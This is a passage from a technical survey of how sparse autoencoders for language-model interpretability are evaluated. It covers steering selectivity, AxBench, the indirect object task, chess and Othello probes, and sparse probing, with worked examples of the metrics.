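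completeness of concept j: Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ

The sums are negative entropies, and the base of the logarithm makes both scores run from 0 to 1. With four concepts, a latent that matters for only one of them has a disentanglement of 1, one whose importance is split evenly between two has 0.5, and one whose importance is split evenly among all four has 0. Completeness is the equivalent score for each concept. It is 1 if only one latent matters for predicting the concept and falls as the importance is spread over more latents.

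The other two scores measure whether the information is there and how easy it is to extract:

informativeness of concept j: Iⱼ = 1 − prediction error

explicitness of concept j: Eⱼ = 1 − area under the loss–capacity curve

Researchers measure informativeness with a probe trained on the latents. For explicitness, they train a series of increasingly powerful probes, plot loss against capacity, and scale the area under the curve to lie between 0 and 1. Explicitness is high if the simplest probe does as well as the more powerful ones.

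Together, the scores correspond to degrees of identifiability. If informativeness and explicitness are both 1, the latents contain the true concepts up to an invertible linear transformation, so every concept can be recovered but may be mixed across latents. If all four scores are 1, each concept has its own latent, though the order and signs of the latents may differ from those of the concepts.

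All the SAE designs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. So most latents responded to one concept, and simple classifiers could recover all the concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents. This spreading is called feature splitting. For example, an SAE may learn separate latents for different positive words.

To measure how concepts were split across latents, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of latents. For most SAE designs, probe performance levelled off at about ten latents per concept, close to that of a probe on the full activation. For the ReLU SAEs, it was still improving at 50. Even voice and tense, which have only two values each, therefore usually needed more than one latent.

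Ten latents alone can't explain a very low completeness score. In an SAE with 10,000 latents, a concept shared evenly among ten of them would have a completeness of 0.75 if the score is scaled to the number of latents. The classifier behind the importance table probably also gives some weight to many redundant latents that a restricted probe doesn't need. For someone looking for a concept, the count of about ten latents is more useful than the completeness score.

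### Steering one concept and watching the others

Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues predicted before running the test that steering one concept should leave the others unchanged. If most latents respond to only one concept, raising the latent for science should make the model's output more scientific without changing its tense. Any failure should come from weak effects, since a single latent would carry only part of its concept.

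For each concept value, they took the latent that correlated best with the label, set it to five times its highest value on the training sentences, and decoded the result back into an activation. They then added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that the steering was the only change to the activation. Probes on the final layer measured how far each concept's log-odds had moved, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).

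Writing Δ(i→j) for the change in concept j after steering the latent for concept i, the two ratios are:

selectivity of i = |Δ(i→i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(i→j)|

independence of i = |Δ(i→i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(j→i)|

Selectivity is the effect of steering a latent on its own concept, divided by the total effect on unrelated concepts. Independence is the effect on a concept of steering its own latent, divided by the total effect of steering all the unrelated latents. Both totals exclude other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more "past" has to make it less "present". They also exclude the target itself, so the ratios can exceed 1. For example, if steering the science latent moves science by 4 and all unrelated values by a total of 2, selectivity is 2.

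| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M independence | Pythia-70M selectivity | Gemma-2-2B independence | Gemma-2-2B selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
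| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The main numbers are means, and those in brackets are the best single cases. Steering raised the intended concept but also moved many unrelated ones. Every mean is below 1, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect. The best cases are much better, so some concepts could be steered with fairly small side effects.

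The side effects in these ratios are summed over many concept values, which makes the ratios easy to misread. If all eleven values count, each has seven to nine unrelated ones, and a latent that moved everything equally would have a selectivity of only about 0.12. A selectivity of 0.29 then means the target moved a little more than twice as far as the average unrelated value. At 0.84, the best mean in the table, the target moved nearly seven times as far, which shows real control over the concept, though still with side effects.

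Correlating science with positive sentiment in the SAE's training data didn't consistently make steering worse. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered six of the twelve means and raised the other six, so the entanglement can't come mainly from the correlation that Mueller and colleagues introduced. The SAEs also ranked differently on selectivity than on label MCC. SSAEs were at or near the top at finding concepts, but TopK SAEs had higher mean selectivity in all four comparisons.

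In one example, steering Gemma-2-2B towards science with a TopK SAE led it to continue the prompt "Once upon a time," with a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When science was completely tied to positive sentiment in the SAE's training data, the story was about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition.

### Additive effects are not separate effects

The side effects might occur because latents interfere with each other. To check this, Mueller and colleagues tested for disjointness, which holds when the effect of steering two latents together equals the sum of their separate effects. They steered pairs of latents at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times their highest training value and compared the actual change in log-odds with the predicted sum. The two matched almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variation that the prediction explains) between 0.98 and 1.00 for every design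 and both models.

So the side effects don't come from interactions between latents. If raising the science latent also makes text more positive, it does so by about the same amount whether or not someone is steering sentiment as well. This makes the side effects predictable but doesn't remove them.

The high R² is probably better evidence of how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B respond to added vectors than of whether the SAEs found separate mechanisms. An SAE's decoder is linear, so steering two latents adds two vectors to the activation, and these vectors don't interact with each other. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, any pair of vectors will pass the test, even two unrelated to any concept.

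### Why good detection did not predict selective steering

Like label MCC, DCI-ES does not use the decoder. Steering adds the latent's decoder direction to the activation, and its effects depend on how later layers process that direction, so an SAE with perfect detection can still steer badly.

For example, suppose a model represents positive sentiment along (1, 0) and science along (0.6, 0.8), and each concept is either present at strength 1 or absent. Suppose also that an SAE has learned both directions exactly. Its encoder computes sentiment from an activation (x, y) as x − 0.75y, and science as 1.25y. A sentence with both concepts has activation (1.6, 0.8), and both latents equal 1. A sentence with only science has activation (0.6, 0.8), so the sentiment latent is 0 and the science latent is 1. The SAE detects both concepts perfectly in every sentence, so label MCC and all four DCI-ES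 scores can be 1.

Suppose a later layer scores science by taking the dot product of the activation with the science direction. Sentences without science score 0 or 0.6, and sentences with it score 1 or 1.6, so a threshold of 0.8 classifies every one correctly. But adding 5 units of the sentiment direction raises the science score by 3, which puts every sentence above the threshold. Steering science by 5 units also raises the sentiment score by 3. Steering both by 5 units raises the science score by 8, the sum of the separate effects. This small model shows perfect detection, perfect additivity and large side effects, much like those in the experiment.

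The low selectivity could have other causes. A latent's decoder direction may be wrong, for example because of hedging. The model itself may also link the concepts, since natural text about science probably differs in tone from text about dragons. In that case, an accurate intervention on one concept should also affect the other, and the low selectivity would be due to the model rather than a fault in the SAE. Mueller and colleagues checked that each final-layer probe responded only to its own concept, but steering at five times the highest training value can push activations well outside the range of the probe's training data.

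Judging selectivity also requires a comparison, but the table contains only SAEs trained on the generated sentences, with no public SAE and no supervised direction such as a probe's. The public SAEs were much sparser than the ReLU versions and might have steered with fewer side effects. If a supervised direction had equally large side effects, the problem would be steering with a single direction, not SAEs.

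Mueller and colleagues checked whether they had picked the wrong latents. They repeated the experiment with latents chosen by gradient attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributes to the final probe's output. The effects on the target became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. Gradient attribution selects latents for their large effects on the target and doesn't penalise those that also affect other concepts.

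Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the grammar's sentences are far less varied than typical SAE training text, and that four concepts are few. All four are categorical, so the study can't show how SAEs handle continuous quantities, such as a price or a date. The researchers see their work as a way to find out why and when steering fails, and leave how often it fails in practice to larger benchmarks.

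### AxBench and its 500 concepts

One of these benchmarks, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), replaces the hand-written grammar with a language model that can write text about almost any concept. The main dataset has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Both models are the instruction-tuned (chat) versions.

Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from short descriptions of the latents in GemmaScope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma models. The descriptions are published on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents. A language model wrote each description from examples of the text that activates the latent. One description is "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues". Each concept therefore starts with a latent that is supposed to represent it.

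For each positive example, GPT-4o-mini then answers an ordinary instruction and works the concept into its answer. For each negative example, the Gemma model answers an instruction with no mention of the concept. The test set also has harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in a different sense. Each concept has 144 training examples, which together cost less than one US cent, and about 72 test examples.

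Concept detection is scored by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, each method pushes the model towards the concept while the model answers an instruction. GPT-4o-mini then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

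| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | n/a |

These are averages over the four layers. Difference in means uses the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones as a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for detection and steering together. Prompting tells the model to include the concept. It was by far the best way to steer, and SAEs did much worse.

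The headline detection average of 0.695 understates how well SAEs can detect concepts, because it uses the latent that Neuronpedia's description pointed to. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to pick the best latent, the average rose to 0.917, close to the supervised methods. So the SAE often did have a latent that could detect the concept, but the description pointed to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues attribute SAEs' poor performance at least partly to these automatic descriptions, which they say tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

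But 0.917 isn't impressive either, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 without using the Gemma model's activations. When GPT-4o-mini works a concept into a text, it tends to use obvious words for it, so a high AUROC on these examples may show only that a latent responds to certain words.

The equal mix of positive and negative examples also makes detection look easier than it would be in practice. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1 percent of examples were positive. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.28 for SAE latents chosen by description and from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference in means.

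The steering results support Mueller and colleagues' finding across far more concepts. Using labelled examples to choose latents greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe shows this even more clearly, as it was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering. The gap between detecting a concept and controlling it is therefore not unique to SAEs.

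### What AxBench gives up for scale

AxBench covers hundreds of concepts instead of four, in longer and more varied text, and anyone can add a concept by describing it. But its labels, unlike the grammar's, are not guaranteed to be correct. A positive label means only that GPT-4o-mini was told to include the concept, and it may have followed that instruction badly. The ordinary negatives are answers to instructions shared across all concepts, and some could contain a common concept by accident.

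GPT-4o-mini generates the examples of each concept and also judges whether the steered answers contain it. If it interprets a concept unusually, a method trained on its examples has an advantage over an SAE, which is not trained on them.

The other loss is control over the rest of the text. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge is also likely to mention San Francisco, tourists and engineering, and AxBench has no labels for these. Its steering score penalises off-topic or garbled answers, but it wouldn't fall if steering towards the bridge also changed every verb to the past tense. Measuring selectivity and independence requires several labels on the same text.

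The results also depend on technical choices. For Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base model because none existed for the instruction-tuned version. They steered by adding a latent's decoder direction to the activation. When they instead fixed the latent at a chosen value, which is closer to Mueller and colleagues' method, the average SAE score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

### Replies: choosing latents by their effects

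Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong latents for steering. They distinguish input latents, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output latents, which influence what the model writes next. Describing a latent by the text that activates it does not directly show how it influences the output.

To tell the two apart, they project a latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and take the 20 tokens it favours most. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest triggers that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the model becomes to produce a token from the list:

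output score = P(steered) − P(original), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the probability of the list's highest-ranked token, r is that token's rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The calculation needs no labelled text.

In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, latents with high input scores were common in early layers and those with high output scores in late layers. Few latents had both. One latent responded strongly to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it had no visible effect until the model began to repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a latent with an output score of 0.81 for "hair" led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

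Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with a high enough output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

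Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But much of the gain appeared before they applied the filter. Their unfiltered rerun already scored higher than AxBench had reported, and nearly three times as high at layer 31. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain this. Compared with their own rerun, the filter raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and by 21 percent at layer 31. The filter still clearly helps, but small differences between methods in AxBench mean little when a rerun alone can nearly triple a score.

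Each concept in AxBench comes with one latent, so when the filter discards a latent, it also discards that concept. The scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting are still averages over all the concepts. Filtering is fine for someone who wants to know which latents are worth using, but it doesn't help someone who needs to steer a particular concept whose latent failed the test.

Later work supports the distinction between what activates a latent and what it does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes both and tests each description by experiment. For example, one latent activates on words about cats but promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Among latents with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7 percent had input and output meanings that were not equivalent, though many of these meanings may still be related, as they are for cats and cuteness.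 On AxBench, choosing latents with the agent's help led to better steering than filtering by output score.

One concept can be spread over several SAE latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice in experiments with several steering methods and tasks. Latents whose directions were close to a probe's direction steered about as well as the top-ranked ones, so adding them may recover parts of a concept that the SAE has split. This fits Mueller and colleagues' finding that a concept typically needs about ten latents.

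Choosing latents better can therefore make SAE steering stronger, but may not make it more selective. The latents that Mueller and colleagues chose using gradients had much larger effects on their targets but slightly worse selectivity. AxBench's scores could not have shown that trade-off.

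## Known tasks and board games

AxBench relied on a language model to judge whether steering had worked. When researchers already understand a task, they can compute the correct outcome instead. For example, if they edit an activation to change one name in a prompt to another, the correct outcome is what the model does when given the prompt with the other name. Board games allow a similar check on detection, because a program can work out from the moves which piece is on each square.

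### The indirect object task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. For example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject, whose name is repeated (John), and the order in which the two names first appear. The prompts draw on 216 names. GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one about 99 percent of the time.

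Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced the task to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to ignore it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Testers therefore know where to make an edit and what it should do. Changing the indirect object in the name movers' output should change the answer, while changing the subject there should have little effect.

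### Supervised feature dictionaries

A supervised feature dictionary is a set of directions computed from labels, one for each value of each attribute. To get the direction for Mary as indirect object, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations of all prompts with that label and subtracted the average over all prompts. The dictionary then approximates each activation with three directions:

a ≈ average + u(object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(order = object first)

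Suppose each activation has two numbers and the overall average is (1, 1). If the Mary prompts average (3, 1), Mary's vector is the difference, (2, 0). If the Anna prompts average (1, 2), Anna's vector is (0, 1). To turn Mary into Anna in the activation (3.2, 1.5), we subtract Mary's vector and add Anna's, which gives (1.2, 2.5).

Plain averages work here because the three attributes vary independently. If Mary usually appeared with John, her average would contain part of his vector. When attributes are correlated, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares. Averages also offer some protection against irrelevant attributes, because if no linear probe can predict an attribute better than a constant guess, its vectors shrink to zero as the data grow.

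They compared SAEs with this dictionary in three ways. For approximation, they replaced activations with their reconstructions and checked whether the model could still do the task (sufficiency). They also removed the reconstruction and kept only what it had missed (necessity). If the reconstruction held everything relevant, the model should now do as badly as it does with the average activation:

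necessity = 1 − |L(removed) − L(average)| / |L(clean) − L(average)|

L is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names. If substituting the average activation lowers L from 3.3 to 0.3, but the removal lowers it only to 0.9, necessity is 0.8.

To test control, a search algorithm removes and adds a limited number of latents to bring the activation as close as possible to the changed prompt's activation. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it does with the changed prompt's actual activation. The search can choose different latents for every prompt and ignores what they mean, so an SAE can pass without having one latent per name.

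To test interpretability, the researchers matched each latent to the description that best predicted when it fired, such as "Mary is the indirect object and comes first" or a group of names. They then checked whether latents with good descriptions mattered to the model's answer.

The supervised dictionary passed the control test. Its edits gave the correct outcome more than 80 percent of the time. For the subject, however, this is weak evidence in many places, because making no edit often gave the same answer.

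### Training on task sentences and on web text

Makelov and colleagues trained one group of SAEs on the task's sentences and another on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Both groups used the classic ReLU design with an L1 penalty.

| Test | Trained on task sentences | Trained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Significantly worse than the supervised dictionary, but usable | Notably worse again |
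| Control | Can edit the order, and to a small extent the indirect object, with 2 to 6 latents | Often needs 32 or more latents, with edits that can replace nearly the whole reconstruction |
| Interpretability | Many latents with good descriptions | Many latents with good descriptions, of similar kinds |

As a baseline, the researchers trained SAEs on task sentences with the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These controlled the model about as well as the SAEs trained on 250 million activations from web text. So for editing this task, the directions learned from web text were no more useful than random directions with strengths fitted to the task.

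But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training text. The task SAEs had 1,024 latents and settings chosen for the task. The web SAEs had 8,192 latents, of which 20 to 90 percent almost never fired, depending on the SAE. Makelov and colleagues say they did not tune either group exhaustively. The web SAEs also had many latents with accurate descriptions, which is consistent with the good detection scores of the public SAEs in Mueller and colleagues' study. Training on general text seems to weaken detection only a little, but its effect on control is harder to judge from SAEs with so many inactive latents.

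In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) revised their conclusion about control because two newer designs, TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, were competitive with the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. At least part of the weakness in the 2024 results therefore came from the older design.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

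The supervised dictionary also helped show how the SAEs trained on task sentences went wrong. One name mover's activations represent both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either changes L by about 0.5. The SAEs nevertheless had latents for almost all the indirect objects but very few of the subjects. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion. They tried up to 8,192 latents, 100,000 training examples and penalties spanning two orders of magnitude, but never found latents for more than 22 of the 216 subject names.

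They suspected this happened because the indirect-object vectors are slightly longer than the subject vectors. To test this, they subtracted a fraction of each indirect-object vector from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more subject latents appeared. Synthetic activations built from pairs of random vectors, with lengths matched to the real ones, produced a similar effect. A slightly larger component in the same activation can therefore make an SAE miss information that the model uses.

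Over-splitting is the opposite problem. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs often spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with the same order and no other obvious connection. SAEs trained with different random seeds or different data split this order more similarly than expected by chance, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

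In a toy model, Makelov and colleagues drew activations from two round clouds of points, one for each value of a concept. An SAE with many suitably random latents had a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, at every L1 penalty and even with unlimited data. The extra latents probably lower the loss by reproducing the scatter within each cloud, which carries no information about the concept. This may be one reason Mueller and colleagues needed several latents even for voice and tense.

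### Is the supervised dictionary the right answer?

The comparison assumes that the object, the subject and their order describe well what the model computes. There is evidence for this, because a bad choice of attributes fails the tests. When Makelov and colleagues described the prompts by their first, second and third names instead, the dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly.

More than one description can pass the tests. A dictionary with a separate vector for each combination of name and position gave almost the same reconstructions. The model could also represent Mary as a large vector for female names plus a small correction. Editing a name would still be easy, taking two changes instead of one, but a cosine similarity test could mark the small correction as wrong. Or each latent could cover a few names, with each name belonging to several latents. Makelov and colleagues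 think their SAEs came closest to this arrangement.

For this reason, the control test is more convincing than a search for matching directions. It still requires edits to be expressible with few latents, and it favours concepts that people chose. A low score shows that an SAE is inconvenient for changing names, but does not show that it has misdescribed the model.

### SAGE: finding the place automatically

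The method needs a map of the relevant heads, which researchers have for few tasks. Venhoff and colleagues designed SAGE to find the locations automatically. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and estimate how much the answer would change if one head received another head's output from the altered prompt. Running the model separately for each connection would be slow, so they use attribution patching, which estimates the effect from gradients:

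effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ½(g + g′)

Here a and a′ are the activations for the original and altered prompts, and g and g′ are the gradients of L at that connection. A large effect suggests that the attribute passes through the connection. Venhoff and colleagues average this effect over 250 prompt pairs, keep the strongest connections, and check them by substituting average activations. They then fit a supervised dictionary by least squares at the selected heads.

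The other obstacle is that Makelov and colleagues had to train an SAE for every location they tested. SAGE avoids this by using existing SAEs trained on the residual stream, to which each attention head adds its output. It keeps the active residual-stream latents whose directions align best with the head's output and fits new strengths for them by least squares.

With this shortcut, the encoder only determines which latents are available, so its errors in estimating their strengths no longer affect the result. But the SAE was never trained on that head's output alone, whereas the supervised dictionary was, so a failure could come from the conversion as well as from the SAE.

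On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on sufficiency and necessity, and over 90 percent of its edits succeeded. Public SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 latents did worse, and even 16 changes to their latents usually failed to edit the subject or the order of the names.

Venhoff and colleagues then tested induction, in which a model sees a pattern and continues it when it recurs, on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on both approximation measures and made more than 80 percent of edits correctly. The SAEs again did worse, but larger ones did better than smaller ones. In one group of connections in Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with 65,000 latents made the correct edit in 25 percent of cases with two changes, compared with about 5 percent for one with 16,000. With 16 changes, success rose to 40 to 50 percent.

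These results extend the comparison to a new task and a larger model, but the claim that SAGE scales to frontier models goes well beyond the evidence. Induction is a simple task that most language models can do, and the main experiments used ten names. SAGE automates only the search for where an attribute matters. A person still has to list the attributes and write prompts that vary one attribute at a time, which is much harder for a task such as judging whether an argument is sound.

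Researchers can know where to edit and still not know what effect the edit should have. When Venhoff and colleagues edited the subject at the connections SAGE had selected, the model sometimes predicted a general word such as "the". They think the edit weakened the signal to ignore the repeated name instead of redirecting that signal. Makelov and colleagues, who had edited the subject mainly in other heads, did not get this result.

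### Chess and Othello

Board games supply hundreds of exact labels without requiring knowledge of how the model works internally. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models with 512-dimensional activations. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random but legal Othello games. Both were trained only on lists of moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, and linear probes can recover the board position from its activations.

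The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and compared their latents with board properties, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each of 12 piece types on each of 64 squares, and Othello has 128. A latent counts as on when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum value. Coverage takes the best latent for each property and averages over the set G of properties:

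coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(latent i, property g)

Board reconstruction tests how well latents predict the board when combined. For each board property, the researchers use 1,000 games to find every latent for which the property is present at least 95 percent of the times the latent fires. On another 1,000 games, they predict the property whenever any of these latents fires, then compute F1 for the whole predicted board.

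| Measure | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores for each method. The same paper's breakdown by property gives lower SAE scores for chess pieces, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact numbers need some caution.

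Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents respond to a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Suppose 100 positions have a knight on f3, and five latents each fire on a different 20 of them and nowhere else. Each latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. Together they identify every case and have an F1 of 1. An SAE like this can represent the whole board without having a single latent that identifies every knight on f3.

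Results for strategic properties varied widely. The best SAE detected check perfectly but scored only 0.38 on coverage and 0.13 on reconstruction for forks (attacks on two major pieces at once). Probes reached only 0.68 for forks, so the model may not represent them linearly. As with castling rights, the stage of the game can produce a high score on its own. The best SAE scored 0.97 on reconstructing whether the player still has a queen, but an SAE on a model with random weights scored 0.95.

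Karvonen and colleagues removed a similar shortcut by not scoring pieces on their starting squares. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.01 under this rule. Counting the starting squares raised its score to 0.52, because early in a game most pieces haven't moved.

### Whose description of the board?

Exact labels may not match the categories the model uses. In both games, linear probes work when the labels are "mine" and "yours", but not when they are "white" and "black". The models seem to represent the board from the point of view of the player to move. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only activations from just before White's turn, when "mine" means "white" and "yours" means "black".

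One latent fired for a knight on e2 or e7. From the mover's point of view, this may be a single fact, an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank, although it looks like two unrelated ones. A tester who labelled pieces by colour across all positions would have counted the latent as wrong about half the time, when the labels were at fault. Earlier probing work had revealed the right description for chess, but nobody has done that work for most concepts in ordinary language.

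### Can board games rank SAE designs?

The board metrics show differences that L0 and reconstruction quality do not. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on those standard measures, but the larger ones did better on coverage and board reconstruction.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports no significant advantage for Matryoshka SAEs over four other designs in the chess model. They performed comparably when L0 was at most 150 and somewhat worse above that. On SynthSAEBench, however, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best. One possible reason for the difference is that the chess test does not treat a piece on a square as a special case of a broader property, so a design that prevents absorption has little to gain. The Matryoshka researchers based their main analysis on Gemma-2-2B because they considered it closer to real applications.

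*From States to Dynamics* (2026) found much larger differences in Othello. Across eight types of dictionary, each with an L0 close to 219, reconstruction F1 ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. But 219 active latents is a lot for a 512-dimensional activation, and each type's settings were chosen by sparsity rather than by F1. Some of the spread may therefore come from running certain designs far from the settings that suit them.

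## Natural datasets with human labels

Unlike positions on a chessboard, most properties of ordinary text have to be labeled by people, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a biography describes a nurse. These datasets let researchers test SAEs on many more concepts than a small grammar offers, in text that wasn't written for the test, but they can't control what else the text contains.

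### Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can predict a label. The tester runs labelled texts through the model and the SAE, then compares each latent's average value on texts that have a property with its average on texts that lack it:

score of latent i = |mean of zᵢ with the property − mean of zᵢ without it|

The tester trains a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, on the k latents with the highest scores and measures its performance on new texts. Suppose one latent averages 0.9 on positive reviews and 0.1 on negative ones, and another averages 4.0 and 3.7. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.3, so at k = 1 the classifier uses only the first. The score isn't adjusted for scale, so a latent with large values can outrank a more accurate one with small values.

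The meaning of a good result depends on k. At k = 1, it means that one latent nearly matches the label, which is what someone reading latents one at a time would want, whereas at k = 100 it shows only that a hundred latents together contain the information.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used sparse probing to test whether SAEs are useful for building classifiers. It is reasonable to expect that they would be, because if latents match concepts, most classification problems should involve only a few latents. A probe on those latents would have less to learn than a probe on the whole activation, so it should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data.

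The researchers collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks include predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a tweet expresses happiness. Most experiments used GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are larger than those in most SAE tests.

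Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes against five methods that use the activations directly: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. In their "quiver of arrows" approach, a practitioner tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then measures its AUROC on the test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the available methods. This approach prevents the common mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test set.

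With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. This was not very surprising, because a head start matters little when there is plenty of data. The researchers therefore tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
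| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent of examples positive | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, for 8 datasets | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the others, the practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, so SAE probes had many chances to improve the results. The quiver puts SAEs at some disadvantage, because adding SAE probes makes it more likely that the practitioner picks one that does well on the validation data by luck. But the best ordinary probe still did better on average when the researchers compared it directly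 with the best SAE probe.

The distribution-shift results are the most informative about the latents. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so it was closer to a latent for two English words than to one for a kind of room. The researchers also asked a language model to rank latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. On two tasks this raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of the drop.

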